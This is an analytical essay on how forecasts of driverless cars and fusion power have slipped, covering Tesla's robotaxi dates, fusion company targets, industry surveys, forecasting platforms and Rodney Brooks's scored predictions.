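In June 2026, Tesla's entire robotaxi fleet had 59 vehicles and was limited to three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). The actual figures became public only because Texas began to require them.

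Tesla's executives were more guarded on their July 2026 earnings call. They said that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, of which 380,000, or 15%, were in cars with no monitor. Musk had earlier promised expansion at a "hyper-exponential rate" and called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). On the call, the executives discussed the difficulties of particular cities, and one of them, Lars Moravy, pointed out that the rules differ from city to city. This was a change of forecast, although nobody on the call stated a probability.

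The service then grew quickly. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors, seven months after Tesla removed the first of them. Cybercabs began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. By early December the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting.

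Tesla put its total driverless distance at 10 million miles that month, according to another Chinese report, 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That is 26 times July's figure, or a doubling about once a month. The comparison overstates the growth if the later figure includes miles driven without passengers, since July's counted only paid rides. Even so, a forecast in June that the service would never grow, based on its fleet of 59, would soon have proved wrong. Musk's dates were far too early, but the growth he had described may have been starting.

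Tesla fell short of Musk's forecasts for 2026. In January he expected its service to reach "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. Its eight service areas together cover about 1,600 square miles, and several include only a small part of their city. He had also predicted in April 2025 that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026. On 4 December 2026 Texas had 1,958 Tesla vehicles on its register of driverless cars, and not all of them were necessarily in service.

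Dates for smaller milestones slipped too. In January 2026 Musk expected European and Chinese regulators to approve Tesla's supervised system in February. In December he hoped for both approvals by the end of that month, so he was again predicting a wait of about a month. In July 2025 he had said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. When a shareholder asked about this in December 2026, he gave no date, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026).

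That same month, Tesla was preparing to meet one deadline with only a few sales. In 2024 the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee had vowed to shave his head if Tesla sold a Cybercab for $30,000 or less before 2027. Tesla began taking orders from invited buyers in November at $29,990. Musk told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" in December, mentioned the bet and said he hated losing bets. He also admitted that the software an owner needs to free a stuck car wasn't finished, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* (2026). Buyers must pay $299 a month for the car to drive at all, can use it only in approved areas and cannot rent it out as a taxi. Wider sales are to follow in 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

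The car's original appeal was that it would earn its owner money. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) doubted that customers would have any use for it yet, but a table of dates would still record a December sale as a hit.

### Later dates, smaller products and exits

Other companies also missed their target dates for self-driving cars. In 2013, Daimler, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen were aiming for 2020, according to *Tesla Gives Itself Three Years To Develop an Autonomous Vehicle* (Olivier, 2013). None of them sold a car in 2020 that could drive itself without supervision.

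It is hard to establish when the carmakers moved this date. In December 2015 Leftlane News' *Musk* put the consensus among established carmakers at 2025 to 2030, which would be a slip of five to ten years in little more than two years. But CarAdvice's *Elon Musk:: full self-driving technology is two years away*, published the same week, described many carmakers as sharing Musk's earlier forecast of 2020. The reporters may have had different companies or milestones in mind, so an industry "consensus" is a weak basis for measuring a slip.

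Ford revised its forecast for self-driving cars in three ways. In August 2016 its chief executive promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2019 his successor said the industry had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive, and that Ford's first ones would be limited to small mapped areas. Ford then moved the launch to 2022. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly owned. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and judged that profitable, fully autonomous cars at scale were a long way off.

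Waymo made bold early forecasts, then narrowed its product and kept going. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo did invite some Phoenix residents to try its cars in 2017, but with safety drivers. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years and said they could serve a million trips a day. It now provides half a million trips a week, about a fourteenth of that rate. However, opening one limited area at a time made Waymo's dates easier to meet and check.

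The companies disagreed about whether driver assistance could develop into driverless service. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo called that route a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber reaches it. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in saying so. Musk's table of dates fits the description well, but Tesla's driverless miles in late 2026 are some evidence that driver assistance can develop further than Waymo implied.

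Uber and General Motors both gave up developing robotaxis. Uber stopped testing for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and it sold its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors planned to open a robotaxi service through its subsidiary Cruise in 2019, but postponed the launch without setting a new date. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, but lost its permits the next year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

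A company that leaves an industry has revised its forecast without giving a new date, so a table of announced dates doesn't record the change. Suppose five companies all expect driverless cars in 2024. Three change their forecast to 2035 and leave, while two stay and keep the original date. The remaining announced dates are both 2024, but the average forecast of all five companies is about 2031. Announced dates will therefore look more optimistic than the opinions of all the companies that tried.

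But an exit doesn't always mean the company has become pessimistic about the technology. General Motors cited the cost and time of expanding the service, and the competition. A company in fourth place can reasonably leave a market because it thinks someone else will succeed soon. A company that leaves can also return. In December 2026 Uber and its partner Motional removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas, according to a Bloomberg report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Uber now finds the passengers, and Motional supplies the cars.

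### Private fusion companies

Fusion companies give dates further ahead than Musk's, so fewer have come due.

| Company and year | Milestone | Target | Years remaining | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Prototype reactor | 2019 | 5 | Missed |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Reactor ready for use | 2024 | 10 | Missed |
| Commonwealth, 2018 | Electricity on the grid | 2033 | 15 | Open |
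| TAE, 2019 | Start of commercial use | 2024 | 5 | Missed |
| Commonwealth, 2021 | Net fusion energy in SPARC | 2025 | 4 | Missed, later moved to 2027 |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | 2024 at the earliest | 3 | Not reached, goal since weakened |
| Helion, 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | 5 | Open, wording since weakened |
| TAE, 2025 | First power from a 50-megawatt plant | 2031 | 6 | Open |

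Helion Energy, in Washington state, plans to fire two rings of plasma at each other and draw electricity directly from the magnetic field that confines them. It has raised $1.5 billion and reached a valuation of $15.5 billion. When it announced a large funding round in 2021, it said that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Because "as soon as" gives only the earliest possible date, Helion could not, strictly, miss it. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company has since changed the milestone for Polaris from net electricity to "electricity from fusion".

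The new goal is far easier. A machine that draws 100 units of electricity and recovers one unit from fusion would meet it, while net electricity would require recovering more than 100 units. Helion explained on its website that the industry had never defined "net electricity" well and that the term caused confusion. Companies do use "net energy" to mean several things, but net electricity is one of the clearer milestones, and Helion could have kept the target and stated its own definition.

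Helion also signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant called Orion by 2028, with financial penalties if it failed. In 2026 it removed from its website the forecast that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now says there that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028, but doesn't define those operations. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that Orion would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Neuhauser reported that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030.

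Part of this was already planned. In December 2025 the website still promised 50 megawatts only after "an initial ramp-up period", so reaching full power in 2029 would not be a delay. The more important change is that Helion now talks about Orion operating rather than producing electricity. According to Siebens, the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028. It isn't clear whether that includes supplying any electricity. Helion's public wording has moved towards the least that its contract may require, as one would expect if the company doubted that it could produce electricity by then.

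Some outside physicists doubt that Helion's design will work at all, even after a delay. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist who describes himself as a pessimist about all fusion companies, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He called Helion's assumptions "wrong by orders of magnitude". The design also needs the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner, a German physicist, found that they probably can't. Helion replied that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. If the critics are right, forecasts should give more weight to the design never working than to it arriving late.

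Commonwealth Fusion Systems' dates have slipped less. When the company started in 2018, its chief executive said it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years. By 2021 it was aiming for net fusion energy in its SPARC experiment in 2025, and it later moved this to 2027. Its forecast for ARC, the plant that is to supply the grid, has stayed in the early 2030s. This leaves six years or fewer, instead of about eight, to learn from SPARC before ARC has to run. Commonwealth may have allowed spare time in its first plan, or it may be designing ARC in parallel with SPARC. Otherwise, the date for ARC can be expected to slip too.

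In early 2019, the chief executive of TAE Technologies, a Californian company founded in 1998, said that commercial fusion was coming within five years, which could have meant a first licence or a first power plant. By 2024, TAE had neither a power plant nor net energy. It then aimed for around 2030, and in December 2025, when it agreed to merge with Donald Trump's media company, it gave 2031 for first power. Over nearly seven years, the predicted wait had gone from five years to about six. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year, would also have kept the predicted wait roughly the same.

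The American weapons maker Lockheed Martin announced in October 2014 that it would test a compact fusion reactor within a year, build a prototype within five years, and have reactors small enough to fit on a truck ready for use within ten. All three dates passed without such a reactor, and Lockheed never issued a comparable set of new dates.

None of these companies gave a probability, and each has missed only one or two dates. That is too little evidence to show that any of them can't forecast. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is more pessimistic. According to TechSpot, he is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but expects about ten years of testing after that and a commercial reactor nearer mid-century. His laboratory depends on public research money, so he has interests too, but they give him no reason to predict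 an early date for private plants.

### Why the dates are early

Companies name early dates partly to attract investors and staff. Helion published its 2024 date when it announced a funding round. Musk made his "certain" forecast on a podcast run by ARK Invest, a fund manager that held about 8% of its portfolio in Tesla and had set a very high target for Tesla's share price.

Being candid about timelines can lower a company's share price. Tesla's shares fell by nearly 10% after its guarded earnings call of July 2026, erasing more than $140 billion in market value. Some of that was a response to the financial results, but Reuters noted that investors had valued Tesla on the promise of robotaxis and humanoid robots. Missed dates, in contrast, have brought few penalties in court. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by some of Tesla's investors over Musk's forecasts, accepting that the statements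 were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on.

The clearest evidence of a gap between the public date and the engineers' view comes from notes kept by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Tesla's staff spoke to the department in March 2021, two months after Musk had said he was highly confident of self-driving that year. According to the notes, the director of Autopilot software said that a recent claim of Musk's did not match engineering reality. He said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and that Tesla could not say whether that rate would be enough to get there by the end of the year.

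Musk may have been sincere, because extrapolation of that kind is an easy mistake. Suppose a human has to take over from a car once every 100 miles, and that rate must fall to once every million miles before passengers can safely sleep. That 10,000-fold improvement requires about 13 halvings of the error rate. If engineers halve the rate every six months, three-quarters of the errors disappear in the first year and riders notice a large improvement, but the car still needs more than five years of work. Someone who judged progress by riding in the car could sincerely expect success "this year" for several years in a row.

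Uber's internal plans also suggest that companies can sincerely believe the bold dates they announce. Court papers unsealed in 2019 showed that in 2016 the company had planned to have 75,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019. That number was not meant for the public, though managers competing for a budget also have reasons to sound hopeful.

Selection can make announced dates too early even if every company is honest. Suppose ten start-ups each make an unbiased estimate of when fusion will arrive, the true date is 2040, and their errors have a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of the ten estimates will on average be about 2025, 15 years too early. If investors then fund the start-up with the earliest date, the public will hear mostly from the company that most underestimated the wait.

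The people who collect failed predictions add a second round of selection. In 2013, when Musk said three years and several carmakers said 2020, less optimistic carmakers and analysts expected fully self-driving cars in 10 to 15 years, according to Gardner Web's *Tesla Targets a Self-Driving Car in Three Years*. That forecast of 2023 to 2028 looks reasonable now if it referred to driverless services, but hardly anyone quotes it. A list of Musk's misses is therefore poor evidence of what informed people expected at the time, although it is good evidence about Musk.

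The companies have responded to these criticisms. Helion says its 2028 target reflects its experience with seven prototypes. Musk admits the bias, and said at the Cybercab's unveiling, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." He also describes Tesla's slow expansion as deliberate. At the December 2026 meeting, he said the company had to be sure its cars could handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings before it entered a new area. By this account, safety precautions caused some of the delay, and meeting the announced date might have led to injuries.

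The most serious defence of bold targets is that they speed up the work. Suppose a project would take five years at a comfortable pace, but announcing a two-year target gets it done in four. The company misses its target by two years but finishes a year sooner than it otherwise would have. Musk has long run his companies on this principle, and the rush to sell a few Cybercabs before 2027 suggests that public deadlines do affect Tesla's decisions. It also suggests a risk of such deadlines, since the quickest way to meet this one was to sell a car with unfinished software.

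To test properly whether ambitious dates speed up work, we would need to know how long the work would have taken with no target. Waymo, which has made fewer sweeping promises, opened a driverless service more than five years before Tesla ran one without monitors. But Waymo also started earlier and used more sensors, so the comparison is weak evidence. Even if ambitious dates do speed up work, a date chosen for that purpose is not the company's estimate of when the work will be done, and nobody else should use it as one.

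## Repeated surveys and forecasting platforms

The boldest companies get the most attention, so a list of announced dates is skewed toward early ones. Asking every company the same question each year gives the cautious ones equal weight. The Fusion Industry Association, the trade body for private fusion companies, has run a survey of this kind since 2021. Participation is voluntary, and most respondents have an incentive to please investors.

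### Six editions of the fusion survey

From 2023 to 2025, the Fusion Industry Association asked firms, "When will the first fusion plant deliver electricity to the grid?" This is the demonstration-plant milestone, since the electricity need not be profitable. Firms chose a range of years, and the association counts everything up to 2040 as "the 2030s". The counts are in the association's *The global fusion industry in 2023* (2023), *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024) and *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025).

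| Edition | Firms surveyed | New firms | Firms that left | Answers to the question | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | | | Unclear | | | 83% |
| 2022 | 33 | 8 | | 27 to 30 | | 60–67% | 93% |
| 2023 | 43 | 13 | 3 | 40 | 15% | 65% | 88% |
| 2024 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 37 | 14% | 70% | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 8 | | 45 | 7% | 53% | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | 6 | 3 | Unclear | | | 71% |

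The 2021 figure is the least reliable. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *New survey of fusion energy companies throws spotlight on important growing industry* (2021) reported that 71% of firms thought a 2030s target was achievable, while 20% thought fusion wouldn't be ready until the 2040s or 2050s. The Engineer described the target as grid connection. A firm can call a target achievable without expecting to meet it. The percentages are also odd, because no group of 23 firms or fewer can produce both after rounding. The 83% figure comes from the Fusion Industry Association's slides, *The FIA* (2021), and covers "the 2030s or before". That wording matches the wording of the 2022 result, and Nuclear Engineering International (2022) compared the two figures.

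In the 2022 survey of 33 firms, 18 expected grid electricity before 2035, and 93% of those who answered expected it by the end of the 2030s. This implies that 27 to 30 firms answered, since no other total gives a share that rounds to 93%. The 18 were therefore between 60% and 67% of those who answered.

In 2023 the association reported that the number of firms had risen from 18 to 25 and called companies "increasingly confident". It attributed part of the rise to a better response rate, which in fact accounted for nearly all of it. The 25 firms were 62.5% of the 40 that answered, or 65% if the one firm that expected a plant before 2025 is included. That firm's forecast was wrong, and the next year's chart omitted the pre-2025 option.

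*The Global Fusion Industry* (Holland, 2024) put the 2023 result of 88% under the heading "Growing Confidence", although it was lower than the previous year's 93%. The fall also means little. The number of firms giving a date after 2040 rose from two in 2022 to five in 2023, but 13 firms had just joined, so the number could have risen without any firm changing its forecast.

### The slip in 2025

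The association wrote in 2024 that it had "not seen timelines slip", and its figures supported that. In the 2025 survey, the share of respondents expecting a plant by 2035 dropped from 70% to 53%. If the answers are spread evenly within each range, the median date moved from the middle of 2034 in the 2023 survey to early 2034 in the 2024 survey, then slipped by more than a year to the second half of 2035 in the 2025 survey.

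The median answer was in the 2031–2035 range in both years, but the number of firms expecting a first plant between 2036 and 2040 rose from seven to 14.

The drop in the 2035 share was the largest change in the series so far, but neither the association's foreword to the 2025 edition nor World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* mentioned it. The foreword claimed that "confidence is stronger than ever". The World Nuclear News article gave both the 84% and the 53%, and described the companies as still confident in their timelines, which was true of most of them.

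Forecasts for a later milestone changed more. In 2022, 84% of firms expected a fusion plant to be efficient and cheap enough to be commercially viable by the end of the 2030s. In 2025, 66% did (29 of 44 answers).

The passing of a year explains almost none of the drop in the 2035 share. Only five firms in 2024 had named a date by 2030, so few of the forecasts could have expired by the following summer. If the shares were one forecaster's probabilities, ruling out arrival in the year that had passed would lower the 2035 share by less than half a point, but it fell by 17 points.

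However, the share of firms choosing a date can exaggerate how much their views have changed. A firm that moves its best guess from December 2035 to January 2036 has barely changed its forecast, but it no longer counts toward the 2035 share. The survey doesn't collect probabilities for each date, so readers can't tell many small revisions from a few large ones.

### Three readings of 71%

Reports on the 2026 edition disagree about whether the forecast changed. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) described the timeline as unchanged, with 71% of firms expecting the first plant to deliver commercial electricity "by the 2030s". Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) concluded that confidence had grown since 2021, when "over two-thirds" had expected fusion electricity in the 2030s, but the 2021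 figure was also 71%.

If the question was the same in both years, the share fell 13 points, from 84% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) described a plant "delivering power to the grid", which fits the old question. But the words "commercial electricity" could instead refer to the question about viability, in which case the share rose from 66% to 71%. The 71% could also exclude firms that expect a plant before the 2030s, as the 2021 figure of 71% seems to have done. It should then be compared with 78% for 2025.

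The grid interpretation seems most likely because all three reports describe a plant delivering electricity and none links the 71% to cost or efficiency.

### How much do new firms explain?

A survey's result can change even if no respondent revises a forecast. If ten firms say 2034 every year, and ten new firms join and say 2038, the share expecting a plant by 2035 falls from 100% to 50%. This could matter a good deal for the 2026 survey, because at least 33 of its 56 firms weren't in the first edition.

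New firms could explain up to 12.5 points, or about three-quarters, of the 17-point drop in the share expecting a plant by 2035. Between 2024 and 2025, eight firms joined, and the number answering the grid question also rose by eight. If all eight newcomers had named a date after 2035 and every other firm had repeated its answer, the share would have fallen from 26 of 37 (70.3%) to 26 of 45 (57.8%).

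Newcomers can't explain the rest, because they can lower the share of firms naming a date by 2035 but not the number, which fell from 26 to 24. At least two of the firms that had named such a date must have moved it past 2035, skipped the question or dropped out. The true number may be much higher, since some newcomers probably named a date by 2035 and offset other firms that no longer did.

If the grid reading of the 2026 figure is right, new firms don't fully explain that fall either. Even if all three firms that left had been among the 38 naming a date by 2040, and all six newcomers had named a later one, the share would be 35 of 48, or 73%. For it to fall to 71%, either at least one firm changed its mind or a different set of firms answered. The second is quite possible because eight of the 53 firms skipped the question in 2025.

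The association that runs the survey could settle this by comparing only the firms that answered in both years. Outsiders can make part of this comparison, because the association publishes a profile of each company with a date for its pilot plant. For instance, Avalanche Energy, a start-up in Washington state, gave the same dates in 2023 and 2024.

Firms that fold or leave the industry drop out of the survey, and they may well include those whose expectations had fallen furthest. Comparing only surviving firms would remove the effect of newcomers but would still omit the firms that left.

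### More confident about themselves than about anyone

The association also asks when each firm will deliver power to the grid itself. These answers moved in the opposite direction.

| Edition | Own plant on the grid by 2035 | Any plant on the grid by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 2024 | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| 2025 | 31 of 41 (76%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |

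In the 2025 row, 31 firms said their own plant would be running by 2035, but only 24 said the world's first plant would be. A firm that expects its own plant by 2035 must also expect the first plant by then, so at least seven firms either contradicted themselves or answered only the question about their own plant.

The association says its charts differ because different firms answered each question. That may fully explain the differences, since exactly eight firms skipped the question about the first plant. If so, nearly all eight were optimists, and the 53% figure understates the industry's confidence.

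Alternatively, some firms may have given their official target for the first question and their real opinion for the second. A company can hardly tell a trade survey that its plant will be later than it has told investors. It can be more candid about the industry as a whole, because nobody has promised a date for that. If they did answer this way, the 2025 slip is better evidence of what firms believe than their own dates are. Publishing each firm's two answers would show which explanation is right.

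### Surveys of the driverless-vehicle industry

The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed people in the autonomous-vehicle industry every two years since 2021. Its article *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* drew on a survey of 75 executives from car, transport and software companies. The main text of the two later articles, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and *Where to next?*, gives no sample size.

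| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Automated trucks | Average slip since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later, on routes between highway hubs | |
| 2023 | By 2030 | Between 2028 and 2031 | 2 to 3 years |
| 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | 1 to 2 years |

The averages cover several uses of automation. For robotaxis, the slip depends on which McKinsey article one reads. In 2023 the firm reported that the industry expected them at large scale "by 2030", but two years later it gave the 2023 answer as 2029 and the new date as 2030. That is a slip of one year by the later article and no slip by the 2023 wording. The truck date slipped from 2031 to 2032, though 2031 was the late end of the range given in 2023. The 2021 truck date isn't a fair starting point because it was for hub-to-hub routes, which are easier than fully autonomous trucking in general.

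Respondents expected robotaxis at scale in 2026 or later when surveyed in 2021, in 2029 when surveyed in 2023, and in 2030 when surveyed in 2025. Taken at face value, these dates put the wait at five years or more, then six years, then five. The forecast date seems to keep receding, as it has for fusion, though over a shorter horizon.

Forecasts can slip this much without much bad news. If the hazard is constant or unknown, two years without arrival are enough to push the date back by two years or more, about as much as it slipped from 2021 to 2023. The smaller slip since then is consistent with some good news in the industry. By the time of its 2025 article, McKinsey was counting over 700,000 driverless rides a week, mostly in the United States and the rest in China.

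The question also set no threshold for what counts as large-scale. McKinsey's respondents put large-scale robotaxis five years off when companies were already providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so they must have meant something much bigger. Without a threshold, respondents can expect a larger service as the industry grows. The forecast date then moves later even as the industry advances, and no one can check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

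Respondents to the 2021 survey thought that level 4 highway driving in private cars would be possible by 2024 or 2025, at least in early and limited forms. Carmakers had only reached level 3 by then. The 2025 respondents expected robotaxis to be the first commercial use of level 4, and moved the forecast for level 4 city driving in private cars from 2030 to 2032.

The share of respondents who expected the mass market for cars to move towards level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. The largest group in 2025 expected the market to centre on advanced driver assistance in 2035. If each survey had about 75 respondents, as the first did, chance differences in who was asked would alone produce a gap of 13 points or more about one time in nine. A real change in opinion is plausible because respondents also raised their estimates of the cost, but the percentages alone are weak evidence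 for it.

The mix of respondents could matter as much here as in fusion. In 2021, people at start-ups gave earlier dates than people at established companies. If start-up respondents said 2028 on average and those at established companies said 2032, reducing the start-up share from half to a quarter would move the overall average from 2030 to 2031. That one-year shift is as large as the slip reported for robotaxis in 2025. Several developers closed between the surveys, which may have removed either pessimistic or unusually early forecasts from the sample.

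### Treating shares as probabilities

Neither survey collects probabilities, so neither gives a series on which to run a proper test of coherence. The fusion survey comes closest, because it has a fixed deadline. It is possible to pretend that the share of firms expecting a plant by 2040 is a single forecaster's probability and measure how far it moved. The series is 83%, 93%, 88%, 89%, 84% and 71%, if the last figure belongs to the same question. Adding up the squared changes gives

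0.10² + 0.05² + 0.01² + 0.05² + 0.13² = 0.032.

Uncertainty rose by 0.065, from 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141 to 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, while total movement was 0.032. For a coherent forecaster, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average. The imbalance here is not a sign of irrationality, because any forecaster who becomes less sure of something they had thought likely will show it until the question is settled. The total movement is also far below the levels that would be suspicious on one question.

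The result can't show that the firms were coherent either. Fifty firms could each switch their forecast between 2030 and 2050, and the share would stay the same if equal numbers moved in each direction.

### What forecasting platforms add

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid some of these problems. Participants assign a probability to a question that has written rules for deciding the answer, and they can change their forecasts at any time. A dated series of forecasts on a question such as "grid electricity from fusion by the end of 2035" is the kind of record required for the tests. The forecasters also have less to gain from predicting an early date than a company raising money does.

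The group of forecasters on a platform still changes over time. If forty people put the chance at 60% and twenty newcomers put it at 30%, the average falls to 50% even though no one has revised their forecast. A platform can give recent forecasts more weight so that abandoned ones don't hold the average in place, but then a burst of visitors after a news story can shift it. As with the fusion survey, the remedy is to follow the people who forecast on both dates, which is much easier when the platform keeps individual histories.

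A question's rules can also change, or an administrator may have to interpret them. Suppose a question asks whether Waymo will open in Las Vegas by October, and forecasters put the probability at 80%. The administrator then rules that letting in riders gradually doesn't count, and the probability drops to 30%. Forecasters may have learned nothing about Waymo, but an analyst who joined the two numbers into one series would record a 50-point loss of confidence in the technology. Because the two probabilities are for different questions, it is safer to end the series at the ruling and start a new one.

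When a question asks for a date, the platform usually shows the median forecast, but two crowds with the same median can assign very different probabilities to a very long wait. Much of the disagreement between fusion optimists and their critics is about that risk, so a probability for each of several deadlines would be more informative than one date.

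## Two forecasters who kept score: Rodney Brooks and Paul Christiano

Following one person's forecasts over the years avoids the problem of changing respondents, but few people publish dated forecasts and score them later. Two who did so for driverless cars are Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. Brooks thought the industry's dates were much too early, while Christiano thought the sceptics were overconfident and bet money against them.

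### Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions about cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave most of them a "no earlier than" year, meaning they would not happen before that year began. A few had a "by" year, and some were marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He wanted his driverless milestones to be viable businesses, not demonstrations. He also predicted that people would claim things he had ruled out had already happened.

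| Milestone | Date given in 2018 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | Correct, but Brooks found nobody working on one |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2022 | Correct, unless suburban Phoenix counts |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2023 | Correct, by Brooks's account |
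| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | No earlier than 2023 | Correct, by Brooks's account |
| Driverless taxis over wider areas in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Correct, as Waymo was in three at the end of 2024 |
| Major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date nearly safe, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Open, though Brooks has already marked it correct |
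| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | No earlier than 2035 | Open |

Brooks's forecast for the first driverless taxi service was a close call. Waymo opened a public driverless service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020. Brooks refused to count it because remote staff were watching the cars, but Chandler's size was enough to rule it out. He had already objected in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) that Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country. Cruise then opened in San Francisco in 2022, the earliest year his forecast allowed. A critic who counts greater Phoenix as a major city would say he was too pessimistic by more than a year.

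From 2022 onwards, his tables date this item to 2021, although he says he has never edited that column. This looks like a copying error and doesn't affect the result, since the disputed service opened in 2020 and the next one in 2022.

### Correct and too optimistic

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He could be too optimistic even though nearly all his dates have held, because a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the technology arrives before it, not if the technology comes late or never.

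Suppose two forecasters each give a 2% chance of driverless taxis in fifty cities before 2028, but one expects them in 2029 and the other in 2060. Both can write "no earlier than 2028", and both will be right if the taxis haven't reached fifty cities by the start of that year, even though their expected dates are three decades apart.

Such a date also can't be scored like a probability, because Brooks never said what probability he meant by it. A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "no earlier than 2028" means a 95% chance of no arrival before then, a correct forecast scores 0.0025. If it means 60%, the same forecast scores 0.16, 64 times as high. Anyone can also build a perfect record with such dates by setting them far enough ahead.

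Brooks saw part of this problem in his first review. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, set aside pale blue for "no earlier than" predictions that had proved correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later. In 2022 he gave that colour to his prediction about the reserved freeway lane. He had assumed that companies would start with such lanes because they were easy, but the companies were all trying to build cars that needed no special roads. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, asked about this prediction and the one on the self-parking garage, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?"

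Few of his other forecasts about cars could have proved too optimistic. The full table has 18 items, including some on flying and electric cars, and only one has a "by" date. That item is the ban on human drivers by 2031, a forecast he now considers in grave danger of being wrong.

Brooks's dates were still much better than the industry's. In March 2017 he copied a list of predictions by car and technology executives from a website, and he has scored it every year since. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of the 20 predictions had passed and, by his count, none of the 18 had come true. He saved the list before the outcomes were known, so he can't have picked the failures afterwards, though the website may have favoured bold claims.

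### The dispute over remote help

Brooks's 2032 forecast is the most likely to count against him. By the end of 2024, Waymo was carrying the public around San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel. Brooks (2025) admitted that this "looks and feels like" the service he had expected no earlier than 2032. But he created a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than mark the forecast as too pessimistic. The category covers achievements that look like what he predicted but secretly depend on people. In Waymo's case, remote staff can't steer the cars, but they can tell a stuck car to go around a truck.

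Some readers thought Brooks was protecting his record. In calvinfo's Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the commenter bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". In a discussion of the previous year's review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), another reader complained that his standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. A third suggested he let an outside forecasting platform judge the results.

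Brooks replies that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, and that people later lowered the standard to fit what the companies could deliver. He also argues that remote help matters for business, because removing the driver was meant to save a wage, and a company that employs one remote worker per car still pays one.

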